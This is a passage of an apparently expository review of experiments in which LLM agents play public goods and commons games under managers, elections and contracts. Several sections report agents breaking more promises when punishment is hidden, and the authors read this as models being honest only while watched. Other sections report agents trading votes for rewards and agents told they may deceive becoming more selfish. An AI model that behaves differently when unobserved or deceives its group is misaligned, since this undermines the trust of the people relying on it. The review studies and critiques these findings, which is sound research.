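The first two columns help explain such swings because they show the same condition run twice. Gemini's rate fell by 40 points between the two sets of trials, and DeepSeek's rose by 33. Seyedin and colleagues ran two to five trials per condition and gave no estimates of variance.

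Mean contributions show the manager's effect more directly than the share of agents who contributed anything. The figures for managed groups come from those whose elected manager paid 3 tokens a round to hold the job.

| Model | Talk, no manager | Talk and an elected manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
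| Grok 3 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

Across these five models, agents gave an average of 16.5 tokens without a manager and 17.0 with one. GPT-4o agents gave more with a manager and Claude agents gave less. Grok agents' results were supposed to prove that enforcement works, but these agents gave the same amount with or without a manager.

Gemini agents also contributed more often when messages were public. They contributed something in 99.5 percent of decisions with only public messages and in 31.5 percent with only private messages, which was lower than their rate with no messages.

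### Mixed groups with and without a manager

Groups of five agents, each running on a different model, provide a better test of the manager. These agents could talk with or without a manager, so removing the manager did not also remove communication. With an elected manager, agents in all six possible mixtures of models contributed something in 99 to 100 percent of decisions.

| Model left out of the group | Cooperation without a manager | Change after removing the manager |
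|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.5% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini | 90.0% | −9.0 |
| DeepSeek | 86.5% | −12.5 |
| Grok | 85.5% | −13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | −15.0 |
| Claude | 80.5% | −19.5 |

Removing the manager lowered the contribution rate by 9 to 19.5 points in every group that included Qwen, and barely lowered it in the one group without Qwen. Each agent makes a fifth of its group's decisions, so a single Qwen agent that stopped contributing altogether would lower the rate by 20 points. These drops are the study's best evidence that a manager changes what agents do, although each mixture had only two trials without a manager.

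Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can keep one free rider cooperating without a manager, but not two. They note that Qwen and Grok agents both drifted towards contributing nothing when they were in the same unmanaged group, while cooperation stayed at 99.5 percent in a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent. Yet the mixture without Grok also contained only one model that free rode when left alone, and it still lost 13.5 points. Agents in that mixture contributed nothing in 29 of 200 decisions. If those were all Qwen's, the Qwen agent was free riding almost three quarters of the time. Four Claude agents may be better at containing a Qwen agent than four agents running on different models.

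Removing the manager also took away the campaign speeches, the rewards and the only member who could see individual contributions. Any of these could have kept the Qwen agent contributing. The game also allows managers who can only punish or only reward, but none of the twelve experiments compares them. Having both powers may matter among people. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Which is the ideal sanction for cooperation?*, had outsiders sanction the members of a public goods game with 280 students, and cooperation rose greatly when the outsiders could both punish and reward.

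### Who looks like a good manager

In this study, an agent counts as cooperating if it gives even 1 of its 20 tokens, so Claude agents that could not talk scored 100 percent for cooperation while giving exactly half their tokens. At that level, each member earns 26 tokens a round, halfway between what members earn when nobody contributes and what they earn when everyone contributes everything.

Seyedin and colleagues also rank the models as managers by how much their groups earned. This measure has a different problem, because rewards in the Hierarchical Game create tokens. The manager pays 1 and the worker receives 3, so the group gains 2. With $C$ for the group's total contributions, $P$ for punishment tokens and $R$ for reward tokens, the group's earnings in a round, above its endowments and before any salary, are

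$$0.6\,C - 4P + 2R$$

Full contributions add 60 tokens a round, and a fully spent reward budget adds 20. A manager that gives out all its rewards therefore adds a third as much as full contributions would, even if the workers contribute nothing.

| Model | Fixed manager | Elected manager | Rotating manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 340 | 334 | 340 |
| Grok | 330 | 310 | 309 |
| Gemini | 323 | 328 | 326 |
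| DeepSeek | 310 | 296 | 305 |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 270 | 305 |
| Qwen | 227 | 230 | 209 |

These are tokens earned per agent over the game, above the starting balance. They cannot all be right if the formula is. Twenty rounds of full contributions and full rewards, with no punishment, would bring each agent 320 tokens, but several of the groups earned more. One explanation is that the program never charged managers for their rewards. Each reward token would then add 3 to the total, the ceiling would rise to 360, and the ranking would depend even more on who spent the budget. (Seyedin and colleagues say that the order of the models was the same under every type of manager, but Gemini overtakes Grok in two of the three columns.)

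The manager and workers in these groups also ran on the same model, so a high score could reflect good workers as much as a good manager. To separate the two, the researchers put a fixed manager running on one model in charge of four workers on another.

| Manager | Workers | Cooperation | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
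| Grok | Qwen | 95.0% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2% | 13.4 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude from the cooperation rates that the workers' model determines whether they cooperate. The contributions suggest that the manager's model also matters a great deal. Claude agents gave twice as much under a Grok manager as under a Qwen one, and Qwen agents gave 5 tokens more under Claude or Grok than under GPT-4o. Qwen agents also cooperated far more under managers running other models than under a Qwen manager, where their cooperation rate was 56 to 76 percent.

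None of these managers punished or rewarded anyone, according to the published record. If that is correct, they raised contributions by talking or by the threat of punishment. But the best group's recorded earnings were 1,520 tokens, and contributions alone can bring at most 1,200. Either some rewards went unrecorded or the program calculated earnings differently from the published rules.

### Paying the manager and hiding the punishment

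Seyedin and colleagues next paid the elected manager a salary of 5 tokens a round, and agents made private offers of deals more often. Offers per hundred decisions rose from 12.0 to 26.0 among Qwen agents and from 20.0 to 23.8 among Claude agents. They rose from zero to 7.2 among Gemini agents, 4.2 among DeepSeek agents and 1.4 among Grok agents. GPT-4o agents made none with or without the salary. The researchers compare this to a familiar problem in human politics, where a well-paid office attracts people who put their energy into winning it.

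An offer of a deal is supposed to exchange votes for rewards. But in three of the four examples that Seyedin and colleagues print, one agent only suggests that both contribute more, without mentioning a vote. Claude's example does ask for one. Nobody has yet checked the automatic classification against human judgement, so some of the apparent corruption may be ordinary coordination. The two sides kept only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end.

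Paying the manager a salary seems to have left groups worse off, although the published totals are higher with a salary. Claude groups earned 1,436 tokens when the manager drew a salary and 1,374 when the manager paid 3 tokens a round for the job. But over twenty rounds, the salary adds 100 tokens and the charge removes 60. Without these payments, the totals are 1,336 and 1,434. Across all six models, groups with a salaried manager earned 98 to 137 tokens less on this adjusted measure. This assumes that the published totals include the manager's pay, as the payoff formula implies.

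A salary can also make a punisher more trustworthy. *Punishment*, a review of research on people and other animals, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' punishment promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from punishing. The manager's salary in the Hierarchical Game was also a flat fee, but the agents had to compete for it in an election.

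Another experiment varied who learned about punishments. In the standard game, everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. In the anonymous version, the target noticed only that tokens were missing. The share of broken promises rose from zero in the standard game to 2.0 percent in the anonymous version for Claude, 2.4 percent for GPT-4o and 4.3 percent for Grok. It stayed at zero for DeepSeek and at about 21 percent for Qwen. Gemini agents broke 4.2 percent of their promises in the standard game, 7.3 percent in the anonymous version and 11.3 percent in a third version, where only the target learned what had happened.

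Seyedin and colleagues take this as a sign that most models are honest only while someone is watching, but the numbers are very small. Five agents send at most 500 public messages in five games of twenty rounds, so 2 percent is ten messages or fewer. The definition of a broken promise is also loose. A classifier turns a vague statement of support for cooperation into a promise of about 17.5 tokens, and an agent that then gives 12 counts as having broken it. The punishment was also not really anonymous, because only the manager could punish anyone.

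### Elections that nobody lost

In groups of agents running on the same model, the sitting manager won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok. The agents did not vote as a bloc. Seyedin and colleagues report that challengers split the opposition vote, which lets a manager win with two of five votes if the other three go to different candidates. They recommend term limits and more varied groups.

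The evidence that mixing models makes a difference is weak. If managers were equally likely to lose in both kinds of group, all four defeats would still occur in the mixed groups about 16 percent of the time. The count of 27 is also puzzling, because six models with five games each and at least three elections per game would give at least 90 elections.

Keeping a manager is a failure only if someone else would do the job better. In a same-model group, every challenger runs on the same model as the manager, so a challenger may do no better. In the mixed groups, nearly everyone was already contributing, so voters had little reason to replace the manager. To test whether agents can use an election to correct a mistake, researchers would have to start them with a bad manager, such as one that punishes high contributors.

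People do seem able to use elections this way. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect a leader who decided what everyone contributed. Groups chose public-spirited leaders, replaced those who did not bring about full contributions, and ended up providing the public good in full. In some groups, however, a bare majority exploited the other members. In another experiment, *A Simple Twist of Fate*, leaders decided how to share out what the group produced. Elections led to fairer sharing, but contributions were much the same as when nobody could replace the leader.

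### Authority that people accept

In 2011, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman published the best-known test of whether an elected punisher works better than an unelected one. It involved about 1,540 members of 50 farmers' associations in Uganda. Grossman's *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (2011) describes it in full.

The farmers played in groups of about ten. In each round they received 10 coins, worth about half a day's wages, and decided how many to put into a pot that the researchers doubled and shared equally. After two rounds, some groups chose a monitor by lottery, others chose one by secret ballot, and the rest had no monitor. Monitors no longer contributed or received a share of the pot. They could spend 1 coin to take 3 from any player whose contribution they disapproved of, and gained nothing by doing so. Nobody was allowed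 to talk.

Farmers with a randomly chosen monitor contributed 15.0 percent more than those without one, and farmers with an elected monitor contributed 25.4 percent more. The difference between the two monitored groups appeared in the first round after the selection, before any monitor had punished anyone. Both kinds of monitor punished about the same number of players, so their behaviour does not seem to explain the difference. But punished players raised their next contribution by almost 1 coin if the monitor was elected and by 0.57 if the monitor was randomly chosen. Grossman concludes that people defer more to an authority they have chosen. Elected monitors were more often male, wealthy and educated, but these traits did not predict how much the others gave.

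How much the farmers benefited from this is less clear. Without a monitor, they gave somewhat less than half of their coins. On that basis, the extra contributions under a random monitor brought each remaining player about 0.6 or 0.7 coins a round, roughly what the average player lost to fines.

The gain was about 1.1 coins under an elected monitor, so players were roughly half a coin better off. The monitors ended up with about 8 coins a round, against about 14 for an ordinary player in a group without a monitor. Counting the monitors' loss, even groups with elected monitors earned slightly less in total over the four rounds than groups without one.

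Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, combined the experiment with data on the farmers' real associations. According to Grossman's figures, farmers who knew how their association had chosen its manager were about 12 percentage points more likely to sell their crops through the association. This correlation may not be causal, since committed members may also take more interest in how the association works.

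The Qwen agents in the Hierarchical Game showed the opposite order, cooperating more under a fixed manager than under an elected one. This also has a human parallel. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people by how they had behaved in an earlier game and put the uncooperative ones together. These groups contributed a lot when the researchers imposed rules with heavy punishments, but not when the groups could vote to change the rules. An election may do little for a group of free riders, even if it helps a group that wants to cooperate.

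Concentrating the power to punish may also protect cooperators. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, compared a single punisher with punishment by all members. People often punished cooperators only when every member could punish. In those groups, when players had somewhat unreliable information about one another, punishment escalated and wasted much of what the group earned. However, the single punisher did not raise cooperation. Teo's agents also punished high contributors, so a manager might prevent the same waste among LLM agents, but the Hierarchical Game can't test this because it has no version with peer punishment.

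### Agents who submit to a sovereign

In an older experiment, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLM agents would create an authority without being given one. Their paper, *Artificial Leviathan*, is named after the seventeenth-century book in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all, and escape it by submitting to a sovereign. They simulated this with nine agents running on GPT-3.5, a model now mainly of historical interest.

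Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, agent A beat agent B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $s$ is an agent's strength. Most agents had similar strengths, so a typical fight was close to a coin toss, with the stronger agent winning about 57 percent of the time. An agent that conceded became the robber's subordinate. The superior could then take anything it wanted and was supposed to protect the subordinate from others.

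All four standard runs ended with every agent under a single sovereign, in one case on day 21. Across 85 runs, including those with altered settings, robberies fell from 39.1 percent of actions before all agents came under one sovereign to 3.7 percent afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7 to 73.7 percent and offers to trade from 13.2 to 22.8 percent. Dai and colleagues think these results closely match Hobbes's account.

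The rules make this outcome very hard to avoid. Conceding is permanent, and a superior who concedes brings all its subordinates along. The number of independent agents can therefore fall but never rise, and after eight concessions by independent agents only one is left. As long as there is some chance of a concession, a sovereign will eventually emerge. The rules also partly explain the fall in violence, because they forbid subordinates from resisting their superior or acting against it.

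The prompts also caused the war by telling agents that they were self-centred, that no ethical considerations restrained them and that robbery, unlike farming, would raise their social position. Scarcity cannot explain the robberies, because an agent eats 1 unit of food a day and one with 10 units of land harvests an average of 5. The daily harvest is the amount of land times a random number between 0 and 1.

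A setting called top-p restricts a model to its most probable words. When Dai and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, the agents only robbed and resisted, and the move to a single sovereign came later or not at all. Conceding was apparently not the model's most probable answer. With looser sampling, agents occasionally conceded, and because each concession was permanent, the concessions accumulated.

Agents normally remembered their last 30 events, and those with shorter memories took longer to unite under a sovereign. The prompt told agents to concede only after losing to the same robber many times, and an agent that has forgotten its fights cannot count its losses. Numerical traits such as aggressiveness and covetousness had little effect. The covetousness scores may have been hard for the model to interpret, because the prompt described a scale from 1.1 to 1.6, while the published mean and spread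 would put only about one score in 25 in that range.

Dai and colleagues measured peace by counting actions rather than what the agents had left, so a sovereign that quietly took most of its subordinates' food would hardly have changed the result. In the human experiment by Gross and colleagues, members who had handed over power could take it back in any later round. The most powerful members spent their own money on punishing free riders and earned less than the group average.

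## Elected leaders without the power to punish

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) used a framework called AgentElect to study agents that fish from a shared lake and elect a leader. The leader can propose limits, report what everyone caught and open the discussion, but cannot fine, reward or stop anyone. Groups with elected leaders caught more fish than groups without a leader, and their fish stocks usually lasted longer. It is hard to tell how much of this the election caused, because the groups also differed in their members and in what the agents read before their first catch.

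### How a month works

The lake follows GovSim's basic rules, but a standard group has eight agents and a run lasts six months. Regrowth is also less predictable. Each month the program draws a growth factor at random between 1 and 3, so the remaining fish double on average. In groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates, and each month has six steps:

1. **Policy.** Each candidate publishes an agenda with its principles, its fishing quotas and its plan for enforcing them.
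2. **Election.** The voters read the agendas in random order, and each casts one vote and explains it. The candidate with the most votes wins.
3. **Harvest.** The agents see the winner's agenda, and each privately decides how much to catch.
4. **Report.** The leader alone receives the true figures and writes a report for the others.
5. **Discussion.** The leader opens a conversation of up to 50 messages.
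6. **Reflection.** Each agent notes what it wants to remember next month.

The leader can lie in the report, although rival candidates may expose the lie once they see the figures in later months.

Each candidate has a persona based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against others'. An altruistic candidate gives up its own gains to help others, and a prosocial one wants everyone to do well. An individualistic candidate cares only about its own outcome, while a competitive one wants to beat the others. A balanced group has one candidate of each type. Groups that lean altruistic have a second prosocial candidate instead of the competitive one, and groups that lean competitive have a second individualistic candidate instead of the altruistic one.

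For comparison, some groups had a fixed leader with one of the four personas, and others had no leader. The researchers ran each kind of group ten times under each of two prompts, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also ran groups of 20 agents on GPT-4.1, which brought the total to 640 runs.

The prompt asks candidates for an "enforcement approach", so they promise fines, lower quotas and suspensions, but the simulation cannot carry out any of these. As *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* points out, no vote in AgentElect authorises a binding action. Some agents noticed this. In one discussion, a prosocial leader named an individualistic agent that had caught 10 tons. The agent replied that it would keep doing what was best for itself "as long as the rules are loose", and asked for quotas with real consequences. An altruistic agent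 answered that it preferred discussion to punishment.

### How much each agent can take

Faulkner and colleagues define a sustainable catch as the most that each agent can take if the lake is to be full again next month. Suppose the lake holds $S$ tons and can hold at most $M$, the growth factor is $\rho$, and each of $k$ agents takes $\psi$ tons. The $S - k\psi$ tons left in the lake regrow to $\rho(S - k\psi)$. Setting this equal to $M$ and solving for $\psi$ gives

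$$\psi = \frac{S\rho - M}{k\rho}$$

or zero if the result is negative. With eight agents, a full lake of 100 tons and a growth factor of 2, each agent can take (200 − 100) / 16 = 6.25 tons. With 20 agents, the figure is 2.5 tons.

This threshold is stricter than the one Piatti and colleagues use, which only requires that the stock not shrink. If the lake holds 50 tons and the fish double, their threshold lets the group take 25 tons, while this one allows no catch, because the lake will only be full again if nobody fishes.

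The figure of 6.25 tons also assumes average regrowth. If the growth factor is 1, any catch shrinks the stock, and if it is 3, each agent can take 8.33 tons without shrinking it. A bad month therefore lowers the limit by more than an equally good month raises it. The sustainable catch from a full lake averages about 5.6 tons per agent across all possible growth factors, or 45 tons for the group.

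### Who wins

Voters mostly chose altruistic or prosocial candidates. In balanced groups, these candidates received three to four votes a month, while competitive candidates often got none. GPT-4o voters tended to favour altruists. GPT-4.1 voters preferred prosocial candidates early on, but altruists gained support later. Individualists did well in some Gemini groups, especially when the prompt allowed deception. Support could therefore shift during a game, unlike in the Hierarchical Game, where Seyedin and colleagues found that sitting managers almost never lost.

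Faulkner and colleagues take these choices as a sign of rational voting, but the selfish candidates stated their intentions in their agendas, so voters could easily rule them out. One individualist's agenda included a plan to "create divisions among the other fishermen". Another proposed a quota system that "appears fair but subtly favors me". A harder test would include selfish candidates whose agendas sounded just like an altruist's.

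Greedy candidates kept fishing after they lost elections. In balanced GPT-4o groups, competitive candidates caught an average of 11.5 tons a month, nearly twice the sustainable catch from a full lake, while altruistic and prosocial candidates caught about 4.7 tons each.

Losing candidates also kept taking part in the discussion. The researchers measured influence by counting how often agents named one another or invited one another to speak. On one measure, which gives more weight to attention from prominent agents, individualists were the most influential candidates in groups that leaned competitive. However, being named for overfishing also raises an agent's score, so a high score may partly reflect complaints.

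### How much a leader adds

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare, measured as the group's total catch, by 55.4 percent compared with having no leader. It raised survival time, the number of months before the lake collapses, by 128.6 percent. The gains over fixed leaders were 16.7 percent for welfare and 35.5 percent for survival time.

These gains are larger than those calculated from the study's tables. Each kind of group had the same number of runs for every combination of model, group size and prompt, so the overall averages should be the simple averages of the table values. On that basis, elected leadership raised the catch by 43 percent and survival time by 58 percent over no leader. Over fixed leaders, it raised the catch by 14 percent and survival time by 29 percent.

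The table compares groups without a leader with groups that elected one. Under the honest prompt, agents were told to be open about their reasoning, and under the deceptive prompt they were free to conceal it.

| Model and group size | Prompt | Catch, no leader | Catch, elected leader | Months, no leader | Months, elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | Honest | 118 | 179 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
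| | Deceptive | 118 | 168 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | Honest | 153 | 178 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| | Deceptive | 127 | 133 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | Honest | 114 | 213 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| | Deceptive | 129 | 206 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | Honest | 100 | 161 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| | Deceptive | 100 | 134 | 1.0 | 3.1 |

Groups with elected leaders caught more in every row, but most of the gain in survival came from GPT-4o and the larger GPT-4.1 groups. Under the honest prompt, Gemini agents without a leader kept their lake going for almost the full six months but caught only 114 tons. With an elected leader, they caught nearly twice as much, and the lake lasted about as long.

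The published margins of error make some of these averages look far too precise. The average catch for GPT-4o groups with elected leaders under the honest prompt has a margin of 1.4 tons, but it combines averages for three kinds of group, which have margins of 15 to 23 tons. The 1.4-ton figure matches a calculation that uses only the differences between those three averages and ignores the variation between individual runs. A margin of about 12 tons would be more realistic. The lead of 60 tons over leaderless groups is still convincing, but the lead of 11 tons over the average fixed leader could easily be due to chance.

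### Whether the election is responsible

Averages over all models, group sizes and prompts show how much the results depended on the leader's persona. Equality runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more equal catches.

| Group | Total catch | Months survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 120 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Fixed leader, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed leader, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
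| Fixed leader, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Fixed leader, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Elected leader, balanced group | 175 | 4.7 | 0.70 |
| Elected leader, leaning altruistic | 164 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| Elected leader, leaning competitive | 176 | 4.3 | 0.73 |

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elections on all three measures. With GPT-4o under the honest prompt, they caught 220.6 tons, against 178.6 for groups with elections. They also caught more in six of the other seven combinations of model, group size and prompt.

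The average catch under fixed leaders is low mainly because it includes competitive leaders, whose groups usually emptied the lake in the first month. Without them, the average rises from 150 to 166 tons, close to the 172 tons for elected leaders. Elections therefore seem to help mainly by avoiding bad appointments. That is useful if nobody knows in advance who would lead well, but whoever appoints a leader may know enough to choose better than at random.

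Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to elections, because the groups had different members. Groups with a fixed prosocial leader contained no competitive or individualistic personas, whereas every group with elections contained at least one self-interested candidate, who kept fishing after losing. A group could therefore elect the best leader available and still catch less because of the losing candidates.

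The comparison with leaderless groups has the opposite problem. Most groups with elections included an altruist, but leaderless groups had none. Altruists often took very little (about 2 tons a month in balanced GPT-4.1 groups of eight), which left more fish in the lake whoever was leading. Altruists can't explain the whole gain, though, because groups that leaned competitive had none and still caught 176 tons, compared with 120 without a leader. The competitive-leaning groups did have a prosocial candidate, who usually fished moderately.

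The order of events may matter more. In groups with a leader, the agents read an agenda, often with a quota in it, before anyone fished. Groups without a leader had no agenda and could talk only after the first harvest. Curvo and colleagues had already traced many early GovSim collapses to this order of stages. All the leaderless groups of 20 emptied the lake in the first month, before they could talk. Some of the benefit of a leader may therefore come from having a written quota before the first catch.

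*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership*, a related version of the study, attributes the improvement to "structured leadership", an explanation that fits these results better than elections do. To isolate the effect of voting, researchers could keep the same four candidates and agendas but choose the winner by lottery. A second comparison group could have no leader but receive a quota before the first harvest.

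### Permission to deceive

The deceptive prompt told agents they could conceal some of their reasoning or manipulate the information they presented publicly. With every model, groups with elected leaders caught less under this prompt. GPT-4.1 groups of eight had the largest drop, from 178 to 133 tons, and their survival time fell from 5.4 to 3.3 months. Gemini groups barely changed.

Results from the GPT-4o groups suggest that the prompt did more than encourage lying. Their average catch fell only because it dropped from 171 to 122 tons in groups that leaned competitive. It rose slightly in the other two kinds of group. In the groups that did worse, competitive candidates' monthly catch rose from 11.1 to 23.6 tons, and individualists' rose from 6.1 to 14.5. The candidates may have treated permission to deceive as permission to be selfish in general, because catching more fish does not require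 deceiving anyone.

The examples of leaders' reports contain little outright lying. The two from leaders under the deceptive prompt both list every agent's catch correctly. In one, the agents had tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The competitive leader doubled the 100 tons, subtracted the 144, and reported that 56 tons were left. Faulkner and colleagues see this as an attempt to reassure the group falsely, but the leader may have applied the growth factor too early by mistake.

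The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify leaders' statements in discussions. The share of cooperative statements stayed at about 0.7 for prosocial leaders and 0.36 for competitive ones under both prompts. Only the altruists' share changed noticeably, falling from 0.74 to 0.64. The other agents would therefore have had little chance of telling from a leader's tone that the leader was free to deceive them.

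### Leaders with extra rights to the resource

AgentElect's leaders had the same fishing rights as everyone else. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent an advantage without holding an election. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original 120. In the equal version, they all decide at the same time and can take up to 30 dollars each. A boss can also take up to 30 dollars but decides last, after seeing what the others took. A king also decides last and can take everything that remains.

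| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The full study covers eleven models and reports survival rates up to 87.3 percent lower than in groups of equals. Giving one agent the last move was enough to ruin GPT-4o-mini groups, even though a boss could take no more than a worker. GPT-4o groups survived under kings, who took an average of about 30 percent of what remained each round. In one run that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o king took very little until the final round, when it took a large share.

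These results show that a leader can ruin a shared resource without a selfish persona. AgentElect's competitive leaders had such a persona but no extra rights, and their groups also emptied the lake nearly every time. Nobody in the king experiment could vote, so it doesn't show that elections would restrain a king.

### When survival, equality and total catch disagree

Groups that emptied the lake in the first month scored 100 for welfare, because they caught all 100 tons. They could also score well for equality if everyone took a similar amount, even though nothing was left for the next month. The leaderless groups of 20 scored 0.85 for equality, higher than any of the groups of 20 that held elections.

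In AgentElect, a higher equality score means a more equal catch, so a score of 0.97 means that the agents caught nearly equal amounts. Faulkner and colleagues sometimes label these scores a Gini index, which can mislead readers because a Gini coefficient is normally 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality. GovSim's scores also rise with equality, because Piatti and colleagues subtract the Gini coefficient from 1.

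Survival can be just as misleading as equality. The table below shows groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents under the honest prompt.

| Group | Total catch | Months survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 100 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Elected leader, leaning altruistic | 117 | 5.0 | 0.69 |
| Elected leader, balanced | 160 | 5.8 | 0.61 |
| Elected leader, leaning competitive | 207 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| Fixed leader, prosocial | 173 | 6.0 | 0.95 |

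Groups that leaned altruistic survived for five of the six months on average but caught only 17 tons more than groups that emptied the lake immediately. The survival figures imply that eight of the ten runs lasted all six months and the other two ended in the first month. The eight surviving groups caught about 20 tons a month, less than half of what a full lake can sustain. Their altruistic candidates took 0.7 tons each and their individualists took 2.0, both below the sustainable catch of 2.5.

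In groups that leaned competitive, the competitive candidate took 6.5 tons a month, far more than its share. The lake survived because the others took much less than they could have. The competitive candidate's extra catch raised the total, since those fish would otherwise have stayed in the lake. These groups caught 207 tons and shared the catch more equally than the groups that leaned altruistic.

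Total catch excludes the fish still in the lake after the sixth month. A cautious group may leave a nearly full lake that could feed its members for years, so the total underestimates the value of restraint if the group will go on fishing. If the game ends after six months, the leftover fish are wasted.

In Borah's experiment, earnings and the efficiency score conflict even more directly. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. A group that takes nothing earns 120 dollars a round, or 1,440 over twelve rounds, while a group that takes the sustainable 60 dollars earns 80 a round, or 960 in total. But the efficiency score rises with the amount taken, up to a maximum of 1.00 at 60 dollars a round. In groups of equals, GPT-5 agents scored 1.00 and earned 925 dollars, while GPT-4o agents scored 0.81 and earned 1,052.

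## Voting on contracts and mediators

AgentElect's leaders could announce a fishing quota, but the other agents didn't have to follow it. Contracts and mediators bind the agents who accept them. Under a contract, players pay one another depending on what they do. A mediator is a neutral party that acts for any player who delegates a decision to it. In *CoopEval*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues had LLM agents design contracts and mediators, vote on the designs and decide whether to use the winner. They compared the results with those from non-binding mechanisms, namely repeated play and reputation systems.

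### Four dilemmas without any help

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. A player therefore earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

The study used three other games:

- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting a price of 5 by 1 brings 6 points instead of 5, and the same temptation leads step by step down to 2.
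- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust another 4 dollars to a partner whose business quadruples the money. The partner decides whether to share the proceeds.
- In the public goods game, three players each contribute or keep 1 point, with a multiplier of 1.5.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own points. Each combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions across the study.

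With no mechanism in place, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, including Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. Ordinary models cooperated more than reasoning models in the group-choice experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, but these newer models do not show that difference. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

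The prompt may also matter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, whereas an agent told to maximise its own points is following instructions when it defects in a one-off game. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time (20 percent in the public goods game). This doesn't look like generosity, because in some cases it worked out that one action was always better and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

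### From a proposal to a binding rule

Each agent first designs a mediator or a contract. All the agents then see the designs and choose among them by approval voting, in which each agent marks every design it approves of. The design with the most approvals wins, and a lottery breaks ties.

A mediator's design lists what it will do for each possible number of players who delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good design cooperates if both players delegate, which earns them 2 points each. It defects if only one delegates, so the other player cannot exploit the one who did. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. A mediator that cooperates for a lone delegator would be a bad design, because the other player could defect and earn 3.

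A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs. Suppose the winning contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points:

| Choices | Points without the contract | Points with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

A player who cooperates now earns 2 points whatever the other does, and a player who defects earns 1. When both cooperate, nobody pays anything, and when both defect, their payments cancel out. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice, because defecting brings 1 point more in the original game. The payment only moves points between the players, whereas the punishments in most of the earlier experiments destroyed tokens.

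### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players. In a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no player gains by deviating alone. They show that if another outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, each mechanism creates a new equilibrium in which the players receive the better outcome's payoffs.

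For repeated play, the proof has everyone cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. A defector gains 1 point once and loses 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, the expected number of further rounds is $\delta/(1-\delta)$, so cooperating pays if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 0.5$$

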